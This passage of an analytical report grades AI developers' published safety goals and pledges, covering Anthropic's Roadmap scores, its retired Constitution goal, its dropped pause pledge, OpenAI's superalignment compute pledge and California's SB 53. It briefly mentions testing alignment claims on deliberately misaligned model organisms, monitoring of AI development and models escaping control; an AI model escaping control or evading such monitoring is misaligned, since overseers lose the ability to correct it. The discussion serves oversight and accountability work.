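| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate for oversight, high for the non-interpretability parts of alignment assessment, moderate for the interpretability parts | Rule for updating the Constitution reworded on 10 July | Retired on 19 October, with some parts done less fully than intended |
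| World-class internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | None | Met on 6 October |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None in the summary | Added on 19 October | Open |
| Fully automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | None in the summary | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring | 1 January 2027 | None in the summary | None | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None in the summary | Added on 19 October | Open |
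| Levelling up security across the board | 1 July 2027 | None in the summary | Two areas added on 19 October | Open |

For the archived goals, Anthropic usually stated its confidence below the summary, in the details, so anyone who plans to grade the open goals should save the details as well as the summaries.

Some of the successes depend on a generous reading of the goals. Anthropic announced the moonshot launch on 2 April, a day after the target date, and recorded that it had finished "by April 2nd". It may well have finished on 1 April, but a strict resolver would check the exact date. The policy goal was to propose ways to manage the industry's risks globally, and Anthropic counted a framework on what governments should do in the near term as meeting it. That seems fair, since the framework is a substantial set of proposals and came out in June, before the deadline.

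The provable inference project was meant to develop a way to sign a model's outputs so that people could trace them to a particular set of weights. This would make it easier to catch an attacker who secretly altered a model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems, and says it has already caught one harmless glitch by signing its internal traffic. It then dropped the word "provable" because it thought the term suggested a narrower approach than necessary. The new name may be more accurate, but a grader should still check whether the prototype can "reliably, provably" sign outputs, as the original goal required.

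Anthropic's strongest evidence is for its red-teaming goal of matching all its bug bounty participants combined. It tested an automated system on eight questions from bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September, trying each question against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other.

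The result is impressive, but the 24 comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same eight questions. The best single submission may also understate what hundreds of people found collectively. Anthropic judged that its findings were more substantial in aggregate, which was the test it set in February, and it plans to publish a fuller account. For now, it is reasonable to count the goal as met.

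### The retired alignment goal

The goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution" is much harder to grade. Anthropic retired it 18 days after its deadline of 1 October. The goal should stay in the record, because otherwise a developer could get a perfect score by retiring whatever it failed to finish. The grader still has to decide how much of the work Anthropic had done by the deadline.

Anthropic was moderately confident in the oversight part. It planned to keep the public Constitution consistent with the one it used internally, and to run a "systematic oversight process" over a representative sample of data and rewards from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. In October, it reported that the Constitution was public and up to date. It had run the oversight process at first, but no longer did so routinely because the process had found nothing that its existing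 reviews missed. A recent re-run on a sample of training data flagged nothing.

The case that Anthropic missed this part is a little stronger. In February it said it would make its existing measures "more consistent and systematic", and it's hard to call a process systematic if nobody runs it routinely. Anthropic could still argue that it met this part, since it built the process and ran it.

Stopping may still have been a good decision, because the process was a waste of effort if the training data was clean. But Anthropic had designed it to look for egregious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude could detect, so finding nothing is weak evidence that there were no subtler problems.

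Anthropic also changed the wording of this part. In February, it said that it would update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Since July, the 90 days have started when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which gives it more time because deployment comes after the internal update. Anthropic called the change a clarification, which may be right, but it first stated its confidence about the February wording, so graders should use that wording. Its October update does not show whether it would have met the earlier deadline.

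The rest of the goal concerned alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave. Anthropic had high confidence in the parts that didn't depend on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. These included "thoroughly" red-teaming its own arguments that its models were aligned, probably by testing its methods on model organisms (models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned). In February, Anthropic wrote that it had done several limited exercises of this kind but would need to do more for the work to count as thorough. In October, it said it had done the testing and published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended when drafting this goal". Anthropic did much of the promised work but seems to have fallen short of its own definition of thorough, so a strict grader would count this part as missed.

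Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, because the techniques could take longer than the time available before a release. These parts went better than the work it was more confident about, which fell short. Anthropic says that interpretability has become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards include evidence from it.

### The score

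Six closed goals or parts of goals had a stated confidence. The table shows how much each one adds to the total, which we then divide by six.

| Goal or part | Probability | Squared gap if met | Squared gap if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot launch | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Data-retention report | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Red-teaming | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |
| Constitution oversight | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |
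| Alignment assessment, non-interpretability | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| Alignment assessment, interpretability | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |

If all six count as met, the squared gaps add up to 0.395 and the Brier score is about 0.07. If Constitution oversight and the non-interpretability part count as missed, the total is 1.395 and the score is about 0.23, close to the 0.25 that Anthropic would have got by always saying 50 per cent. More than half of the 1.395 comes from the one high-confidence miss.

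The choice of probabilities matters less than the decision about those two parts.

| "Highly confident" / "high" / "moderate" | All six met | Two missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.85 / 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 / 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The last row assumes that "highly confident" and "high confidence" mean the same thing. Under every mapping, Anthropic looks like a good forecaster if all six count as met, and about as accurate as a coin flip if two don't.

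Small details about dates can matter as much. If Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects on 2 April and the resolver counted that as late, the Brier score with everything else met would rise from 0.07 to 0.22. Few people would think much worse of a company for being one day late, but the score doesn't reflect how near a miss was. A developer that wants some leeway should write it into the goal, for example by allowing an extra week.

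Giving half marks for the two disputed parts doesn't solve the problem. If we set both outcomes at 0.5, the score goes back to 0.07, the same as if Anthropic had met them in full. A probability of 0.65 is close to 0.5, so half marks reward an uncertain forecast when the result is unclear. It would be better to split a goal into smaller pieces that each have a yes-or-no answer, as Anthropic partly did by stating separate confidence levels.

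### Why six cases are too few

If Anthropic were perfectly calibrated under the first mapping and the six results were independent, it would on average meet 4.7 of the six and score 0.15. It would meet all six about 21 per cent of the time, and four or fewer about 39 per cent of the time. Both the generous count and the strict one would therefore be unsurprising, and neither can show that the company is too cautious or too confident.

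To check calibration, we also have to look at each level of confidence separately. Only one of the six parts had "high confidence", and one result can't show whether forecasts at that level come true 85 per cent of the time. Three had "moderate confidence". Even if Anthropic met all three, its true success rate at that level could be as low as 37 per cent, since a forecaster with that rate would still get three out of three about one time in 20.

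With 100 goals at "moderate confidence", the share met would usually be within ten percentage points of the true rate, close enough to tell 65 per cent from 85. Anthropic closed three parts of goals at that confidence level in eight months, so reaching 100 at that rate would take more than 20 years. The six results also aren't independent, because three of them come from one goal and a single change of priorities within the company could affect all three.

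The quickest remedy is to make many more forecasts. Anthropic could break its large security goal into the individual improvements on its list and give a probability for each. It wouldn't need to reveal the sensitive ones, as long as an outside resolver could see them and publish the combined score.

### Forecasting one's own work

Unlike a weather forecaster, a developer can make its own forecasts come true by working harder. Anthropic had moderate confidence that it would meet its red-teaming goal, and it met the goal 87 days early. That confidence may have been too low from the start, or Anthropic may have put in more effort because it had published the goal, but the Brier score is the same in both cases.

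A developer's forecast can also fail because the developer changes its priorities. Anthropic postponed the mock secure environment for this reason, not because the research had proved too hard. A forecast about a developer's own work therefore depends on both the chance that the company will keep the project a priority and the chance that the project will succeed if it does. If each is 80 per cent, the goal has a 64 per cent chance of being met, and an outsider who sees only the combined figure may think the technical problem is harder than it is. Developers could help by publishing both numbers.

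The postponement doesn't affect the score above, because Anthropic stated no confidence for that goal. If it had stated moderate confidence and we graded the goal by its original date, the score would be 0.12 instead of 0.07, assuming all the other goals were met. A developer could improve its record by giving probabilities only for goals it expects to reach, so graders should report the goals without probabilities alongside the score, as we do in the table of goals.

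Developers can also choose easy goals. The two goals Anthropic was "highly confident" of meeting were to start at least one project and to write an internal report, both almost entirely within its power. If it had set and met six more goals like these, even the strict score would have improved from 0.23 to 0.12, although its forecasts about difficult work would have been no better.

We can correct for this by comparing the developer with someone who forecasts the same goals without inside knowledge. An outsider who gave each of the six goals an 80 per cent chance would have scored 0.04 if all six were met, better than Anthropic's 0.07, and 0.24 if two were missed, about the same as Anthropic's 0.23. So in these few cases, Anthropic's distinctions between degrees of confidence added little or nothing to a general expectation that it would do most of what it planned.

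A developer that grades its own forecasts can also reword them or choose flattering labels. "Retired" sounds better than "missed", and "broadly achieved" leaves readers to decide whether something important was left out. But Anthropic has not been especially lenient with itself. It disclosed the missing physical controls and the less extensive red-teaming without being asked, and The Next Web reported that it also revised its February risk assessment for the worse. Outsiders can judge the alignment goal more strictly than Anthropic did only because Anthropic published the unfavorable facts.

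### The value of a public target

Publishing goals could still be worthwhile if doing so gets safety work done, even if the forecasts are hard to score. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, argues this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks public targets are most motivating when they are ambitious but achievable, just as he would run a faster 5K by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

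His main evidence comes from the old policy. Making models robust to jailbreaks required cooperation from many departments with different priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have got as far without a published requirement. But the requirements for much more capable models seemed out of reach and produced little urgency, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached the thresholds.

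This testimony comes from someone who helped design both systems, but he is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks was worth the energy it took, and he says he can't be confident the Roadmap will work. There is no similar company without a Roadmap to compare Anthropic with. The early success in red-teaming fits his account, while the postponed security project shows that a company may miss a public date when other work seems more valuable.

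If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic chose its goals partly because they seemed achievable. When drafting the Roadmap, it asked who would need to be involved in each goal and whether they thought it was doable. A high success rate is partly a result of that selection. But Anthropic doesn't seem to publish goals merely because they are easy to meet. In May, it declined to set another goal on data retention because it thought its internal processes would advance the work anyway.

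According to Karnofsky, embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews now provide the pressure that used to come from the threat of delaying new models. That may well be enough to make people work hard. But employees whose reviews depend on a goal also have reason to argue for an easier goal and a more lenient grade, so the more effective this pressure is, the more the company needs someone outside it to do the grading.

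Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can change its plans at any time, so readers ultimately have to trust it. That is true, and a few graded goals give readers little reason for trust. But the record is better than nothing, and it becomes more useful each time Anthropic leaves a goal unchanged until its due date and then grades it frankly.

A target can motivate people even if the developer expects to miss it. The developer could set a very demanding goal and estimate a 40 per cent chance of meeting it, which would be more informative than setting a safer goal. If it then missed the goal, it would not have to pretend that it had broadly succeeded. Some employees might take such a goal less seriously, but that seems a smaller problem than having a list of goals that nobody ever misses.

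### The goals due by mid-January

Four of the open goals in Anthropic's Roadmap fall due between 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027, around when the company thinks automated research could plausibly arrive. None had a result on 24 November, so it is worth rechecking the page after each due date. It also helps readers to write down their own probabilities beforehand, because people easily believe afterwards that they knew what would happen.

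The two policy goals will be easy to resolve. The December proposal should explain how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. The January goal should get a very high probability, since either a proposal or an explanation for not making one would count. We would learn little about Anthropic's forecasting if it were met.

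The two goals due on 1 January are more informative but harder to grade. For the first, Anthropic wants a system that conducts "effective investigations with minimal or no human involvement", beginning with possible cyber attacks on some of its products. Anthropic doesn't say in the summary how many investigations must succeed or how much human involvement counts as minimal. The second goal, on monitoring, requires "comprehensive" records of all critical AI development activities, but outsiders don't have a list of those activities.

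Anthropic could still settle these terms before the date. For attack investigations, it could have an outside resolver draw 50 cases at random and require that the system reached the same conclusion as an expert in at least 45 of them, with a person only approving the result. For monitoring, it could give the resolver a list of critical activities in December and let her check in January whether each appears in the records.

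## Deciding whether a commitment was kept, broken or rewritten

A fair judgment of whether a company kept a commitment has to start from the version of the policy in force when the company acted, but people often use whichever version they remember. Anthropic has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since 2023, so conduct that would have broken one version may comply with the next.

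### From the text to a verdict

A reader should judge a commitment by the text in force on the day in question, which may survive only in an archive. They should identify five things in it: who had to act, what they had to do, what triggered the duty, when it was due, and which exceptions the developer had allowed itself. For example, the invented developer pledged to publish a risk report before every release. The developer has to publish the report, each planned release triggers the duty, the report is due before the model is released, and there are no exceptions. One of seven verdicts should then fit.

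| Verdict | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did what the text required, on time |
| Late | It acted after the deadline, but the act still served most of its purpose |
| Broken | The duty fell due and the developer did not act, or acted too late to matter |
| Excused by an exception | A stated exception applied, and the developer met its conditions |
| Changed before the trigger | The developer removed or weakened the duty before it arose |
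| Changed after the trigger | The developer rewrote the duty once it had arisen |
| Unknown | The wording or the evidence does not settle the matter |

Meeting a commitment late is a kind of breach, but it should have its own verdict because a delay of a few days often does no harm. In the invented case where the risk report came out three days after the model, the delay did matter, so the verdict is "broken".

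If a developer rewrites a commitment after the event that triggers it, the original duty still applies, because the old text was in force when the event happened. Rewriting the commitment before the event doesn't violate the text, but it may still wrong people who relied on the old version, and it looks worse the closer the event was.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of this problem in four years, and pledged to dedicate 20 per cent of the compute (computing power) it had already secured to the work over the same period.

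The first was a public goal, since OpenAI called it incredibly ambitious and said that success was not guaranteed. In a footnote, the company suggested that the machine learning and safety community might be the resolver, because a solution would have to convince that community. The goal's date is July 2027, so nobody can say yet that OpenAI has missed it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, but could in principle still reach the goal by other means. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had folded the team's researchers into its broader research arm.

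The pledge is easier to judge in one respect, because OpenAI could decide how to use its own computers. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article in Fortune magazine, that the team never received the promised share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it got far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment.

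Kahn's sources were all anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. Leike supported part of their account under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start. They agreed that the team never had close to 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023.

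Even so, this doesn't quite establish a breach. One source told Kahn that the company never explained how it would calculate the 20 per cent. The company could have meant 20 per cent each year for four years, or 5 per cent each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. For illustration, suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips and we measure its contribution in chip-years, where a chip-year is one chip running for one year.

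| Reading | Each of years 1 to 3 | Year 4 | Total | Due after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | About 16,700 |
| 5% each year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | About 4,200 |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 | About 1,700 |

OpenAI promised four times as much compute on the first reading as on the second. By the time it dissolved the team, a little over ten months after the announcement, it would have had to provide about ten times as much on the first reading as on the third. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI had clearly failed on the first reading. But a team that received exactly 5 per cent a year, as the second reading requires, would also never have come close to 20 per cent, so the same evidence can't show that OpenAI failed on that reading. On the third, most of the compute isn't due until the year ending in July 2027.

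The announcement is also unclear about who would receive the compute. At the top, right after introducing the team, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "this effort". Further down, it dedicated the compute to solving the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore argue that work elsewhere in the company should count toward the commitment.

In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* refers to 20 per cent of "its computing resources", but omits that the pledge covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. That limit makes a large difference for a growing company. If OpenAI's stock of chips had doubled every year, 20,000 chips would have been 20 per cent of the total in the first year and 2.5 per cent in the fourth.

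OpenAI assured the senators that it would keep the promise. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) now described the promise as giving 20 per cent to "safety-related research over multiple years". Safety research includes more than the control of superintelligent systems, such as work to stop today's models from helping criminals, and "multiple years" has no clear end. If OpenAI now judges itself by that wording, it has changed the commitment after work on it should have started, and a grader should use the 2023 wording.

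If Kahn's sources are right, the fairest verdict is that OpenAI broke the pledge as most people understood it. It had announced the figure to show how serious it was and to recruit researchers, and few of them can have expected the computers to arrive in the fourth year. On the most literal reading, nobody can tell until July 2027 whether OpenAI kept the pledge. But OpenAI wrote the sentence and only it could have clarified the meaning, so it shouldn't get much benefit of the doubt.

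### Two smaller cases at Anthropic

The shortfalls Anthropic reported in October 2024 are much easier to judge. It finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, so "late" fits that round well. Anthropic said it used the extra days to improve the tests. It also said that it had been unclear about how to record changes to its provisional tests, and that standard prompting techniques might have got slightly better performance out of its models in some tests. The prompting problem matters more, because a test that underestimates a model can miss a dangerous ability, although Anthropic judged that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. The company also admitted the trouble with its sixfold buffer in these disclosures.

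The new version of the policy, which Anthropic published at the same time, allowed six months between rounds of tests, so the round would have been early under it. Anthropic rightly judged the round late, using the old rule that applied when it ran the tests.

A dispute in 2025 concerned a promise that Anthropic had already dropped. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to define the next safety level in advance, so ASL-4 would be defined by the time the company reached ASL-3. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Critics pointed out that it still hadn't properly defined ASL-4, and complained that it had quietly removed the promise from its policy.

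The text in force in May 2025 no longer contained the promise, so the verdict is "changed before the trigger". The critics still had a point, because people who had been counting on a published standard beyond ASL-3 never got a complete one. Anthropic had described some higher capability thresholds by May 2025, but Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards themselves. In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic stopped setting out safeguards so far ahead because it had come to think doing so was "overly rigid".

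### The dropped pause pledge

The pledge that Anthropic dropped on 24 February 2026 was far more important. Version 2.2, in force the day before, required Anthropic to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. An exception allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

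Anthropic did not rely on that exception, and it had not announced that any of its models had reached a threshold for which it lacked the safeguards. Going by the text, the verdict is again "changed before the trigger". Someone who thinks a model had already crossed such a threshold would have to say "changed after the trigger", but it was Anthropic that judged whether a model had crossed one.

Anthropic may have been close to the old policy's trigger when it rewrote the policy. The new policy's threshold for automated research originally had the same wording as the higher of the old policy's two research thresholds. Anthropic later clarified the wording and, on 10 November, 259 days after the rewrite, told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Under the old policy, it might by now have had to choose between a pause, far stronger security and the exception. But the old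 duty depended on what a particular model could do, and Anthropic based its November determination partly on models it had not yet built.

### Karnofsky's case for dropping it

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of policies like this one. In 2023, he wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He now thinks a company can do most of this without promising to pause unilaterally.

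Karnofsky's argument rests on a forecast by Anthropic's leaders, who saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would reach the higher thresholds within about two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time unless the company paused, possibly for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He points out that RAND, whose security scale the industry uses, considers the scale's highest level currently impossible to reach and thinks that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

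If the forecast is right, keeping the pledge would have meant pausing alone, and Karnofsky doubts that this would do much good. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. Governments might not be persuaded, because there is a wide "grey zone" between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work in the grey zone might seem to be raising a false alarm, which could make it harder to persuade people of a real danger later.

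He also thinks the old rules distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little obvious benefit to the public, so he felt pressure to find that models fell short, although he doesn't believe staff made unreasonable judgements. The distant requirements also distorted safety work. Staff could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste effort or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

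Critics asked why Anthropic could not have kept the pledge until it had to invoke the exception. Karnofsky answered that employees would then have had two incompatible plans, one listing what they could achieve and the other listing what would make the risk very low. He also expected that nobody would react much if Anthropic invoked the exception, and that other companies would learn they could drop such pledges once keeping them became inconvenient. He thought Anthropic would do better to explain the change early than to make it at the last moment.

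He thinks a pause could be right in some circumstances, and has a private document describing them, but he has very little confidence that anyone can reliably write down the conditions in advance. He thinks a bad rule can force a company to do something that no one thinks is sensible, or encourage staff to satisfy the letter of a requirement while neglecting its purpose.

The forecast about security is hard to test fairly because Anthropic now has less reason to try to protect its models from states. It has removed the rule that would have made it choose between that protection and a pause. If it still can't protect its models from states by February 2028, two years after the rewrite, Karnofsky will seem to have been right, but the failure could be due to reduced effort.

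Karnofsky's argument about distortion is stronger, and later events fit it. Anthropic announced that it had met the automated research threshold once doing so could no longer force it to pause. Its technology had also improved by then, so the timing doesn't prove distortion. However, the argument applies to every rule with burdensome consequences, including laws, since people have a reason to deny that such rules apply to them. Anthropic could have kept the requirement to pause and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have addressed the pressure on its staff, but not Karnofsky's objection to pausing alone.

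### What Anthropic's staff had said

Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was making a commitment it couldn't later back out of, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding in this way. Some said they were aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't get it. Habryka says Karnofsky was an exception and had always described a weaker commitment.

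In one written exchange, someone complained that the first version of Anthropic's policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause, and called such criticism lazy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it stated clearly where the lines were, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them. Mowshowitz and Habryka think an ordinary reader would have taken him to mean more. Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, calls the exchange a bad example of a real problem.

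Thomas's admission is better evidence than that exchange, because he supports the new policy. He says much of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than Anthropic has since treated them. He thinks this showed poor judgement, and includes himself among those who, in hindsight, acted badly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, asked whether Anthropic had used the pledge to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter regulation. Thomas replied that the policy had definitely played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier of AI. He disputed that it had made regulation less likely, because he thought its purpose was to show lawmakers that such commitments could work.

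This suggests that Anthropic should get two verdicts, one on the written pledge and one on the spoken assurance. It changed the written pledge before the condition that would trigger it was met. But Habryka says he was promised that the company would stay bound even when that became difficult, and no clause about revisions can excuse a company from such a promise. If he reports the conversations correctly, Anthropic did not honour that assurance. How far this counts against the company depends on how senior the people who spoke to him were and whether its leaders knew what those people were saying. Habryka says that some of the people he spoke to had drafted the policy.

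Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic broke promises, and that this will make people less willing to trust it and agreements between companies and governments harder. He still thanks the company for announcing the change openly, which he considers far better than quietly editing the policy just before a release. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should answer for having made the promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn. He said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". That may be a good reason for the new policy, but it doesn't show that the company kept its commitment to people who had relied on the old one.

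Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which Anthropic believed would leave it unable to do useful safety research. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and publish more about its risks, which they considered the best of the three. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard it already had.

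Their main concern about losing the pledge is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a believable warning, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and carries on anyway will not have the same effect. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine he had a related worry, that without thresholds that could halt development, the danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

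### Pledges that the author can rewrite

Williams and Freund were less troubled than others by the loss of the pledge, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They treated the pledge as a forecast of the company's behaviour and gave it a low probability. Hubinger had once predicted a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force a pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By the time Mowshowitz wrote about it, traders put the chance near zero.

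If only the person who receives a promise can release the speaker from it, then a pledge that its author may revise at will does not seem to be a commitment. Mowshowitz draws that conclusion about the new policy and says that Anthropic should replace the word "committed" with "intending". Thomas would say that Anthropic is committed to these things "under this policy".

Each of them is right about part of the pledge. A developer is bound by a text while it is in force. If Anthropic let seven months pass between Risk Reports without first changing the rule, it would have broken a commitment, even though it had the right to change the rule. But any belief that the rule will still be there in two years is a forecast. Applying Anscombe's test leads to the same conclusion. Anthropic can explain why it will publish a report by February by giving a reason for publishing one, but the best answer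 to whether it will still have the rule in 2028 would be evidence about its incentives, its leaders and its past revisions.

A pledge to pause may not require anything of a company for years, so what readers care about depends almost entirely on a forecast of whether the pledge will still be in place by then. The forecast matters less for a duty that applies every few months, because the commitment itself covers most of what readers care about. If a company had a 20 per cent chance each year of dropping a pledge to pause, the pledge would have about a 51 per cent chance of lasting three years. The real odds may well be worse, because the company has most reason to drop the pledge just before it has to pause.

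Karnofsky objects that "we can revise anytime" is not remotely accurate. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and getting it adopted took a year of hard work. Such friction makes a pledge firmer, but outsiders can't see how much there is, and new leaders might be able to remove it quickly. Outsiders also didn't know that this revision was under way. Thomas says that staff could read early discussions of something like the new approach from January 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still contained the language about not training or deploying dangerous models. The proposal might never have been adopted, so keeping that language doesn't show bad faith, but Anthropic could have told readers that it was reconsidering the pledge.

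A fixed notice period would turn part of the forecast into a commitment. Suppose a developer finishes a dangerous model on 1 June, a year before its safeguards will be ready. If it can change its policy at once, it can drop the pledge that day and start selling the model the next. If changes take effect 90 days after it announces them, it has to wait until 30 August. It could avoid the wait by announcing the change on 3 March, but then the public would have 90 days' warning. Readers could therefore count on either a pause or a warning, even if they thought the developer would abandon the pledge as soon as it could.

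The notice has to protect duties that have already arisen, or the developer could wait and then apply the new rule to the old model. The Texas Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 2002, in a case about an arbitration scheme that Halliburton had reserved the right to change or end. The court held that Halliburton's promise was not illusory, meaning so easy to escape that it promised nothing, because the company had to give ten days' notice of ending the scheme and couldn't apply changes to disputes it already knew about. A developer could similarly promise to judge every model by the policy in force when it began to train it.

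Stated reasons bind a developer less, since a company can nearly always find some. They are still worth requiring because critics can test them. Readers can dispute Karnofsky's forecast about security and his account of the pressure on staff only because he published them. Reasons are more useful when given before a decision takes effect, since objections might then change the decision.

Version 3.0 came with detailed reasons, but it took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. A 90-day rule wouldn't have kept the pause pledge in force until the November determination, which was still more than eight months away. But it would have given legislators time to reconsider whether they needed a law, and employees who had joined because of the pledge a chance to argue for keeping it.

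A developer that wanted to go further could let someone else veto changes that weaken its pledges. That person or body would act for the public, who can't release the developer from a pledge themselves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an obvious candidate, although Mowshowitz doubts it would block such changes, given its membership and the company's past conduct. Karnofsky would probably object to any veto, because a company could be stuck with a rule that had become harmful. That risk is real, but the developer could reduce it by writing narrower pledges. A company that wants to be free to change its mind at any time can still publish its intentions, but it should describe them as plans rather than pledges.

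## What the law requires when a published statement fails

Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework faced criticism but rarely a legal penalty. Since January 2026, California's *SB 53* (2025) has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking a pledge in one can be illegal in itself. A developer whose forecast fails does not break the law if it made the forecast honestly and on reasonable grounds.

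### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards, so the state will largely hold each developer to rules the developer wrote itself.

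A large developer that doesn't comply with its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

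The ban exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added the exception late. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

The exception covers a forecast only if it is both reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose the head of safety at the invented developer sincerely believes that a deception test will be ready in time, but has never asked the researchers who are building it. Her forecast is made in good faith but may not be reasonable, so the exception may not protect the company. The state would still have to persuade a court that the forecast was false or misleading when she made it, which is harder than showing that it failed.

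The law is stricter about broken pledges than about failed forecasts, because the exception covers only statements. A developer that forgets to run a test required by its framework has failed to comply, even if the mistake was honest, although a court could consider that honesty when setting the penalty.

A court would have to separate a framework's commitments from its forecasts, as any reader does, because nobody can comply with a forecast. Even when everyone agrees that a sentence is a commitment, they can disagree about what it requires. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and said it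 was confident that it had complied.

SB 53 does little to stop developers from rewriting their pledges. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which can be after the change takes effect. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its RSP on or before the date it takes effect, which is slightly stricter but still doesn't guarantee the public any advance notice.

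### Whether missing a Roadmap goal breaks the law

The duty to comply covers only the framework that a developer publishes to satisfy the law. It doesn't cover Anthropic's RSP, which the company calls voluntary. Anthropic says in a footnote that it deals with the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks", and Williams and Freund identify the relevant one as its Frontier Compliance Framework.

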